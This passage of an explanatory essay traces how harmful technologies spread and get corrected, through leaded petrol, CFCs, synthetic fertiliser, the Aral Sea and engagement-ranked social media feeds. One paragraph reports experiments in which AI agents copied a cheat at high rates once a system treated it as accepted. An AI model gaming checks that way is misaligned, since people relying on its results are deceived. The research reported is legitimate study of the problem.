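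Near misses can add to the delay by making a danger look smaller than it is. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. The wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest homes had prevented a similar disaster in those cases, so outsiders had little reason to worry.

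*Lock-in* is dependence on a technology that is costly to abandon even after its harm is known. Money already spent is a common cause. Suppose a dirty factory costs $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, while a clean one costs $60 million to build and $8 million a year to run. Over ten years, ignoring interest, the clean factory is cheaper, at $140 million against $150 million. But once the dirty factory is built, running it for ten years costs only another $100 million, while switching costs $140 million. Good advice would have been enough to persuade the owner to choose the clean factory before construction, but making the switch worthwhile afterwards would take a fine of more than $4 million a year on the dirty one.

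Owners in this position have a strong reason to dispute the evidence of harm, as the makers of leaded petrol did. A company can benefit even if it eventually loses the argument, because it can keep selling its product while the doubt lasts. Early evidence is often weak, though, so some of the doubt may be honest. Owners can also control what others learn. In his study of ferry and tanker accidents, Rasmussen found that shipowners and the societies that certify ships had not kept legislators properly informed. Perrow describes how the petrochemical industry gave its most dangerous work to outside contractors, whose deaths did not appear in the industry's safety statistics.

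Even a willing regulator needs time. Rasmussen cites an estimate that American regulators typically take 6 to 10 years to develop adequate detailed rules. If use of a technology doubles at a steady rate, it grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Use doubles every | Growth in 6 years | Growth in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 32 times |
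| 1 year | 64 times | 1,024 times |

A product cannot keep doubling its customers forever. One that starts with 1% of its market and doubles every year would pass half the market in less than six years, and then run short of new customers. By then, the regulator would be dealing with a product that most of the market already uses.

The table also counts only the time it takes to write the rule. If the harm takes four years to appear and the rule another six, a product that doubles every two years will have grown 32-fold instead of 8-fold. For a product that doubles every year, finishing the rule one year earlier halves the amount in use when the rule arrives.

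Passing a general rule in advance can save time. American law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, so inspectors can act before anyone has written a rule for a particular machine. But a general rule like this only helps once somebody has recognised the hazard.

Even an hour's delay may be long for AI agents. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* warns that today's institutions assume that human-speed oversight is enough, and that agents may come to interact more with each other than with people before anyone understands how to make this go well.

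### When connections speed up repair

The connections that spread harm can also spread warnings and repairs. An automatic update system can send a software fault to a million computers in an hour, and it can send the correction just as quickly. Perrow acknowledges that fast responses from the centre have advantages in tightly coupled systems, although the people at the centre may not understand what has gone wrong.

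The corn blight supports this objection. The damage was so widespread and obvious that scientists quickly noticed it. By the late summer of 1970 they had identified the cause and a possible solution, according to *The Corn Blight of 1970* (Pataky, 2020). Two years later the solution was in place, and the average yield was 10% higher than ever before. Because most of the crop had the same weakness, one change of seed could fix nearly all of it. The change was possible because corn with normal cytoplasm still existed. Otherwise, breeders would have had to create a replacement first.

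Vaid's experiments show that the timing of correction matters too. In the networks, cheating was 12% after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings and 30% when they did not. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the system had not yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, still far above the rate for agents working alone.

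Connections therefore help most when harm is quick and easy to see, and when people have a working alternative ready. They help much less when harm builds up unnoticed, as in the lake, because nobody sends a warning. Damage can also prevent repair. A computer that no longer starts cannot download the update that would fix it, so someone may have to visit each machine.

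## Leaded petrol, CFCs, fertiliser and the Aral Sea

Leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic fertiliser and Soviet irrigation around the Aral Sea all did what people wanted, but also caused regional or global damage. They differ in how much competition there was, how early people knew of the danger and how long they took to act, so comparing them helps show how much each part of the pattern matters.

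### Leaded petrol

Early petrol engines tended to knock, which means that part of the fuel exploded too soon. Knocking wastes power and can wreck an engine. It gets worse the more an engine compresses its fuel, so it limited how efficient engines could be. In an ideal engine, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work is

efficiency = 1 − 1/r^0.4

where r is the compression ratio. At a ratio of 4, roughly that of cars in the early 1920s, the efficiency is 43%. At a ratio of 8 it is 56%, so the same fuel does about a third more work. Real engines fall well short of both figures, but the possible gain was large.

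In 1921 Thomas Midgley Jr., a chemist at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock. A US gallon of petrol needed only about 3 millilitres. Midgley already knew that alcohol worked too, and had recommended it to other engineers, but it cost more than petrol and a blend needed far more of it than of tetraethyl lead. Alcohol was also less attractive commercially, because anyone could distil it and every gallon used as fuel meant a gallon less petrol sold, whereas General Motors could patent the use of tetraethyl lead. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive.

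Competition only partly explains why General Motors chose lead over alcohol. The company wanted to overtake Ford, but no rival was about to sell leaded petrol first. Lead was more profitable largely because the patent on leaded petrol gave General Motors a legal monopoly.

Competition probably mattered more later, when refiners had to match the performance of each other's fuel. By the mid-1930s about 90% of American petrol contained lead, and by the 1970s almost all petrol in the world did, according to Petroleum Australia's *official end to use of leaded petrol* (2021). Even so, the American Oil Company sold unleaded premium petrol in the eastern United States for decades, so a refiner could refuse lead and survive. But in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission restricted competition on safety by ordering one refiner to stop suggesting in its advertisements that leaded petrol was dangerous.

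### Who knew about the lead

People have known since Roman times that lead is toxic (World Economic Forum, *Leaded petrol officially eliminated in 'milestone' for global health*, 2021). In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that lead from exhausts could collect along busy streets. Midgley took time off in early 1923 to recover from lead poisoning.

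In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead. Some of them became delirious. Workers had already died at two other plants, and several cities and states banned the product. At a press conference he called, Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead and breathed its vapour to show that it was safe.

Ethyl suspended sales in 1925 while the US Surgeon General held a conference. At the conference, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would use leaded petrol before the public noticed. The problem he described was named the Collingridge dilemma more than fifty years later.

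A government committee then spent about seven months examining 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no good reason for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might give a different result and asked for further research. The government left that research to the industry.

For the next forty years, most research on the health effects of leaded petrol came from the laboratory of Robert Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical adviser. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that people excrete it as fast as they absorb it, and that it does no harm below a fairly high threshold. Much of his evidence came from short studies of healthy adult men, which could show little about the effects on small children.

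The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this view in 1965. He had found lead contamination everywhere while measuring the age of the Earth, and he calculated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had treated the usual amount of lead in people as natural, but by then nearly everyone had been exposed to lead pollution. Patterson soon lost research funding from the oil industry.

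In 2021 Rob De Jong of the UN Environment Programme said that leaded petrol had been a mistake from the start, even if people might not have known it then. The caveat is partly fair, since nobody in 1925 had shown that small doses of lead lower children's intelligence. But scientists had warned of slow poisoning, and the firms that profited from lead paid for most of the research into it.

### How leaded petrol ended

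In the United States, a change in car design helped to end the use of leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, and carmakers met the limits with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol for its cars. From 1975 most new American cars ran on it. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol to protect public health, and Ethyl sued and lost. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

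Many poorer countries took longer, partly because their refineries needed new equipment. *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021) reports that when UNEP began a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, the United States, China and India had already given it up, but more than a hundred countries had not. Innospec, one of the last makers of the additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed Indonesian officials to keep selling it. Algeria used up the last stocks in July 2021, a century after Midgley's discovery. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

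### What lead has cost

American cars released more than 200 million pounds of lead in 1979, according to the Consilience Project. Blood tests show that people absorbed it. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead in petrol (Annest et al., *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels Between 1976 and 1980*, 1983).

In *Global Health Burden and Cost of Lead Exposure in Children and Adults*, Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023) estimated that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and strokes in 2019, with a plausible range of 2.3 million to 8.3 million. This is the highest well-known estimate of deaths. They also estimated that children under five lost 765 million IQ points, with a range of 443 million to 1,098 million.

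The Global Burden of Disease study had estimated that lead caused about 0.9 million deaths in 2019, a sixth as many. The estimates differ mainly because the lower one includes only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure, while Larsen and Sánchez-Triana also include other damage to the heart and arteries. There is good evidence for such damage, but estimates of its size come largely from American studies, and many poor countries have tested few people's blood for lead. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between the two estimates.

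The Consilience Project cites such figures in its account of leaded petrol, but they cover lead from every source, including paint, pottery, cookware and battery recycling. They are also for 2019, when only Algeria still sold leaded petrol for cars, although lead from past exhaust fumes remained in soil and in people's bones. It is therefore impossible to work out from these figures how many people leaded petrol has killed.

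An American estimate comes closer to isolating the effect of leaded petrol. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*, combined blood tests with records of how much leaded petrol Americans had used. They estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead, or 2.6 each on average. People born between 1951 and 1980 lost the most. The link between blood lead and IQ comes from studies that followed children as they grew up, and these can't completely separate the effects of lead from those of poverty.

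DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports UNEP's estimate that ending leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million premature deaths each year. This figure also comes from a model, so it is a rough guide to the scale of the benefit.

The Consilience Project adds that lead significantly increased violence, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022) combined the results of 24 studies and found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish large effects. After allowing for this, they estimated that falling lead levels explained between 7% and 28% of the fall in American homicides.

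### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

In 1928 General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Midgley for a safer refrigerant. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. Midgley's team found that certain CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous. General Motors and DuPont sold them under the name Freon, and manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans and foam.

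CFCs really were safer for the people who used them. The harm came from the same chemical stability that made them safe:

1. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine.
3. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light, and each chlorine atom can do so thousands of times.
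4. Over Antarctica, clouds in the very cold air speed up the reactions, and a large hole opens in the ozone layer every spring.

Nobody could reasonably have predicted in 1928 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of it in 1974, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) names man-made chemicals as its primary cause. The damage had appeared suddenly. According to *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries*, the amount of these chemicals in the air had crossed a threshold, much as the pollution in the lake eventually began to kill fish.

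Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, only 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Its first version required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments brought the deadline forward, and these countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the science for years. It looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, because the substitutes would cost several times as much and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. In 1986 it supported international limits, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

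*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont saw a chance to profit from a worldwide limit on CFCs. The limit would create a market for expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply. It would also bind DuPont's European rivals, whereas an American law would have bound only American companies. But self-interest alone does not explain the timing, since DuPont changed its position only after scientists had found the ozone hole and American restrictions seemed likely. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, so it could afford to lose them.

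The treaty also dealt with competition between countries. A country that stayed outside could have gone on making cheap CFCs while others paid for substitutes. Members therefore agreed not to trade in CFCs with non-members, which had much the same effect as the fine on the two fish farms. A fund paid for mainly by rich countries has helped poorer ones switch. In November 2026, members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund's next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

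Every country has ratified the Protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat says members have phased out 99.5% of the substances that damage ozone. The Protocol is probably the clearest case of governments using an agreement to escape a multipolar trap.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* takes these dates from the official 2022 assessment. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

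The Antarctic ozone hole varies so much from year to year that a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992. At its peak, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, and reports that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

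Recovery may take longer than officials expected because of an exemption in the treaty. Factories may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, meaning ingredients of other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of these would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put typical leakage at 3.6%. Use also rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Together, these changes imply emissions of about

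(3.6 ÷ 0.5) × 2.63 ≈ 19

times what they would have been at the expected leakage rate and the level of use in 2000. Reimann and colleagues estimate that recovery outside the polar regions could come 7 years later as a result, with a range of 6 to 11 years.

Cheating has been a smaller problem so far. Some manufacturers secretly made a banned gas, CFC-11, after 2010, but monitoring stations detected it. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* concludes that the effect on the ozone hole by the time of the study was probably very small. If most of the gas went into foam, which releases it slowly, it might delay recovery by about two years.

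Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments therefore amended the Protocol to reduce HFCs as well. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. Choosing substitutes only for their effect on ozone repeated Midgley's mistake, but governments could correct it sooner because a treaty and a monitoring network already existed.

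### Does synthetic fertiliser do more harm than good?

Plants need nitrogen but cannot use it directly from the air. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to turn it into ammonia, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had made the process work in a factory. Farmers wanted higher yields, and those who refused fertiliser would harvest less than their neighbours. States had their own reasons to compete. Germany depended on nitrates shipped from Chile for fertiliser and explosives, and the Haber-Bosch process replaced them in the First World War.

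According to the Consilience Project, almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without the Haber-Bosch process. In *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World*, Erisman and colleagues (2008) estimate that it feeds nearly half the world's population. Both figures depend on what would have happened without the process, since people could have eaten less meat, wasted less food or ploughed up more forest. But no realistic change of that kind would have replaced most of the fertiliser, so the benefit is very large.

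The main harm from fertiliser comes from the nitrogen that crops do not absorb, which is roughly half of what farmers apply. Some of it washes into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae. When the algae die, the bacteria that decompose them use up the oxygen in the water, and fish flee or suffocate. *Spreading Dead Zones and Consequences for Marine Ecosystems* (Diaz and Rosenberg, 2008) reports more than 400 of these "dead zones", covering about 245,000 square kilometres.

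Soil bacteria turn some of the fertiliser nitrogen that crops don't take up into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas about 273 times as potent as carbon dioxide over a century. Ravishankara and colleagues calculated in *Nitrous Oxide* that by 2009 human emissions of the gas were also depleting the ozone layer more than emissions of any other single gas. The Montreal Protocol does not control it.

The Consilience Project lists many more harms and acknowledges that their causal links to Haber-Bosch vary. Some of these links are well established, but other harms on the list would probably have happened without synthetic fertiliser.

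| Harm on the list | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|
| Dead zones and algal blooms | Strong, although sewage and manure contribute |
| Nitrous oxide and other greenhouse gases | Strong. The nitrogen fertiliser supply chain causes about 2% of global emissions |
| Air pollution from ammonia | Strong, although livestock produce much of the ammonia |
| Nitrate in drinking water | Strong for a blood disorder in babies, suggestive for cancer |
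| Heavy metals in soil | Good for cadmium, but it comes mainly from phosphate fertiliser, which Haber-Bosch does not make |
| Fewer minerals in food | Mixed. In a long English experiment, minerals in wheat fell even on unfertilised plots, after farmers adopted high-yield varieties |
| Obesity, diabetes and heart disease | Weak as an effect of fertiliser, since income, processed food and inactivity also matter |
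| Damaged teeth and jaws | Weak. Archaeologists find such damage in farmers from thousands of years earlier |
| City life, genetically modified crops and clearing of the Amazon | Speculative, because each has many other causes |

At least one item on the list is probably wrong. The Consilience Project says that population growth has raised resource use per person more than a hundredfold. But material use per person has roughly doubled or tripled since 1900, and population growth raises total use, not necessarily use per person.

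Adding up a long list of harms would not settle how much fertiliser farmers should use in any case, because the first sack does far more good than the last. Suppose a field's harvest rises as follows, and each 100 kg of fertiliser does damage worth half a tonne of grain:

| Fertiliser | Extra grain in total | Damage | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 4 tonnes | 0.5 tonnes | 3.5 tonnes |
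| 200 kg | 5 tonnes | 1 tonne | 4 tonnes |
| 300 kg | 5.1 tonnes | 1.5 tonnes | 3.6 tonnes |

At 300 kg, the benefits are still more than three times the damage. But the last 100 kg adds only 0.1 tonnes of grain and does five times as much damage. The farmer may use it anyway if it costs less than the extra grain is worth, since other people bear the damage. This is overoptimisation, and it can happen even when fertiliser is a great benefit overall.

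*Pursuing Sustainable Productivity with Millions of Smallholder Farmers* (Cui et al., 2018) describes a ten-year campaign that gave about 21 million Chinese farmers advice suited to their fields. Their yields rose by about 11%, while they used roughly 15% to 18% less nitrogen. Many of them had evidently been wasting fertiliser. Competition should have discouraged this because fertiliser costs money, so some of the harm was due to a lack of information.

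Giving up fertiliser altogether is much harder. Sri Lanka banned imports of synthetic fertiliser in 2021 with almost no preparation, and partly reversed the ban within months as farmers protested. Its rice harvest fell sharply.

### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, on the border of Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the world's fourth-largest lake. The Amu Darya and Syr Darya rivers brought it about 56 cubic kilometres of water a year. It has no outlet, so it lost water mainly by evaporation, which removed about 0.85 metres more each year than rain and snow replaced. Such a lake settles at the size where gains and losses balance:

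area = inflow ÷ net evaporation

With these figures the area is about 66,000 square kilometres, close to the lake's real size. Halving the inflow would eventually halve the lake.

Soviet planners wanted cotton, so they set quotas for the Central Asian republics and built canals to carry river water into the desert. By the 1980s, hardly any river water reached the Aral Sea in dry years. The sea became too salty for most of its fish, and the yearly catch fell from more than 40,000 tonnes in the late 1950s to almost nothing by the early 1980s. Tens of thousands of people lost their livelihoods. Winds blew salt and pesticide residues from the dry seabed over nearby towns. By 2007, the sea covered about a tenth of its original area.

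The planners had expected the Aral Sea to shrink. *The Aral Sea Disaster* (Micklin, 2007) reports that several experts thought this worthwhile, because a cubic metre of water would earn far more in a cotton field than in the sea. They compared the value of the cotton only with the sea's easily counted benefits, such as fish, and left out the local climate, people's health and the risk of salt storms.

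No private companies were competing for customers when the Aral Sea dried up, so this kind of disaster does not require market competition. The quotas also encouraged officials in Uzbekistan to cheat. For years they reported large amounts of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this adversarial Goodhart, as in the story of the cobra breeders.

Defenders of the competition account can reply that the pressure came from rivalry between states. Russia had depended on American cotton in the nineteenth century and suffered when the American Civil War cut off supplies. Soviet leaders wanted to be self-sufficient in cotton. They also needed it for uniforms and explosives, and exports earned foreign currency. Within the country, regional officials competed for money and promotion by meeting their quotas.

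This is partly true, but rivalry explains the demand for cotton better than it explains how planners met it. Many canals were unlined, so much of the water soaked into the ground before it reached a field. A state under pressure to produce more cotton would have gained by saving that water. Farms got water almost free and officials answered only for cotton, which explains the waste better. The reply may also be impossible to refute, because nearly every government has a rival.

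Governments acted late and saved only part of the lake. Soviet newspapers began to discuss the disaster openly in the late 1980s, but after independence in 1991 the republics still needed income from cotton. Uzbekistan kept its state cotton quotas until 2020. In 2005 Kazakhstan, with help from the World Bank, finished a dam that holds the water of the Syr Darya in the small northern part. The water there rose within months, and the annual fish catch has since recovered to several thousand tonnes. Most of the southern part is now desert.

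### Comparing the cases

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Synthetic fertiliser | Aral Sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Engines that do not knock | A refrigerant that neither burns nor poisons | Higher yields | More cotton |
| Who competed | Carmakers, then refiners | Makers of refrigerators and chemicals | Farmers and states | Officials, and arguably states |
| What they left out | Slow poisoning, especially of children | The ozone layer | Rivers, seas and climate | The lake and the people around it |
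| When experts knew | Before the first sale | 1974, after four decades of use | From the 1940s for drinking water, later for dead zones | Before the main diversions |
| Time to correction | 53 years from the first warning to unleaded cars in the US, 99 to the last sale | 13 years from the warning to a treaty | Still incomplete | About 45 years, for the northern part only |
| What brought it about | Catalytic converters, health research and a UN campaign | Visible damage, substitutes and a treaty | Pollution rules and better advice | A dam and foreign money |

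Governments acted on CFCs much faster than on lead, although experts had known for far longer that lead was poisonous. In both cases, progress sped up once a powerful company stood to gain from the change, as General Motors did from unleaded petrol and DuPont did from CFC substitutes. No comparably powerful organisation stood to gain from saving the Aral Sea, and the fishing towns had little influence in Moscow.

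However, four cases are too few to support a general rule, and these four are not independent. The same chemist developed leaded petrol and CFCs for the same company, and DuPont manufactured both. Some of what these two cases have in common may reflect the practices of a few American firms between the wars.

A more serious problem is that all four cases are famous because they caused great harm. Suppose competing firms sell 90% of new technologies, and competition has no effect on whether a technology causes a disaster. About 90% of the disasters would still come from competing firms. Someone who studied only the disasters would find competition in nearly every case and might wrongly conclude that it was the cause.

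To find out whether competition makes technologies more likely to turn out badly, a researcher would need to compare how often they did so with and without strong competition. If 5% turned out badly in both groups, competition would not seem to matter. If 10% did with strong competition and 2% without it, competition probably would matter, provided the groups were otherwise similar. Collecting such a sample is difficult because people seldom write histories of products that caused no trouble. Some harms also have not been discovered yet, and a careful researcher in the 1950s would probably have listed CFCs among the successes for that reason.

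## Feeds and language models trained to win attention

Social media is easier to study than leaded petrol, which nobody could test in a randomised trial. Researchers can change the feed for some users and compare them with users whose feed stays the same. They can also train copies of a language model in different ways. These experiments provide some of the most direct evidence of what happens when software optimises for attention.

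### How a feed ranks posts

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they generally earn more when people stay longer. When a user opens the app, there may be thousands of posts to choose from. For each one, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it or linger over it. These actions are known as *engagement*. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top:

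score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight the company gives it. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it.

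Engagement is a proxy for what people want to see, so Goodhart's law applies to it. But a company that stopped ranking by engagement while its rivals continued would probably lose users' time to them. In Twitter's internal tests, people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a *chronological* feed, which shows the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that when researchers switched some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, those users spent substantially less time on the platforms. Engagement ranking is therefore a multipolar trap for any company that would prefer a calmer feed.

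Companies also copy each other. After TikTok's short videos became popular, Instagram launched Reels and YouTube launched Shorts, both in 2020. However, Facebook was ranking posts by engagement years before TikTok existed. Even a monopolist would want people to scroll instead of sleeping, so rivalry is not needed to explain why companies adopted this objective, although it makes the objective harder to abandon.

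### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and the media. The change was meant to encourage "meaningful social interactions", and he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. *The Facebook Files* (2021), a Wall Street Journal series based on leaked documents, reported that Facebook also made the change because people had been commenting and sharing less during 2017, and staff worried that they might eventually leave.

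According to the Journal, the new system gave a like 1 point, a simple reshare 5 points and a substantial comment 30 points, with adjustments for how close the people were. The following example uses those points and invented probabilities:

| Action | Points | Holiday photo | Political accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Reshare | 5 | 0% | 2% |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 0.5% | 2% |
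| **Score** | | **0.35** | **0.75** |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but the accusation scores more than twice as high because it may start an argument, and long comments count as meaningful interactions even when they are angry.

Facebook's researchers reported that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they published. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Staff proposed giving less weight to posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for some political and health content, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if it would significantly reduce "meaningful social interactions", the proxy measure that the company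 had made a target.

Facebook replied that any ranking system can promote some harmful content and that political division in America is much older than social media. Both points are reasonable. The leaked documents are also a selection, and a Polish party may have had other reasons to become more negative.

Some of the harm may have been easy to avoid. Facebook at first counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the company cut the weight to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall.

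### What people engage with and what they say they want

People may engage with a post because they value it or because it provokes them. To separate the two, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

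The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. (Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.) Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The selected tweets also left readers feeling slightly worse about their political opponents.

Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Using engagement as a proxy for what people wanted to see therefore did little harm on most subjects but worked poorly for politics.

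Ranking posts by what users say they want would make a feed more pleasant but might also make it more one-sided. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by picking the ten tweets that each person had rated most highly out of about twenty. These were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because people had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets worked better, greatly reducing hostility without showing people more from their own side.

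The study covers a single moment, so it leaves out how ranking changes what people write. If people have learned to write angrier tweets because anger spreads, even the chronological tweets were angrier than they would otherwise have been, and the study understates the effect of ranking. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment that Twitter ran with academics on about 2 million users. Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified extreme political groups.

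### Do feeds change political attitudes?

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an angrier feed changes how people see their political opponents or only annoys them briefly. The study involved 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds, so the researchers didn't need the company's help.

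A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment began. For the next seven days, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds it did not alter.

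Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but this doesn't mean the effect would keep growing at the same rate with longer exposure. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere between 0.15 and 4.1 degrees.

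Hiding hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and shared posts. This result may not hold more widely, so it is too early to conclude that a company could hide such posts without losing much to its rivals. Likes and reshares both fell slightly when the extension hid hostile posts and rose slightly when it added them, and even a small loss could matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

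Larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no change in attitudes. In one, researchers working with Meta, which owns both platforms, cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including feelings about the other party and belief in false claims. Switching people to chronological feeds had no significant effect on feelings towards the other party either, and nor did removing reshared posts, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

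These findings may not contradict Piccardi and colleagues, who targeted hostile posts directly. The chronological feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and these effects could have offset each other. Differences between Facebook and X may also help explain the different results.

None of these experiments could measure the effect that Facebook's researchers heard about from Europe. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people gives politicians no reason to write differently, so the participants still read posts written for an engagement-ranked feed. A fair test would require changing the ranking for a whole country. The experiments therefore count against the idea that a feed quickly makes its readers more partisan, but they provide little evidence about how feeds have changed politics over a decade.

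### The 2026 trials over harm to young users

Courts have been considering a different harm. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta pointed out that for most other problems in the same survey, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Surveys like this cannot show how the girls would have felt without Instagram. The newspaper's reports nevertheless led a group of state attorneys general to investigate.

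The first big verdicts came in March 2026, when a New Mexico jury found against Meta and, a day later, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge later refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). By July, Meta had appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

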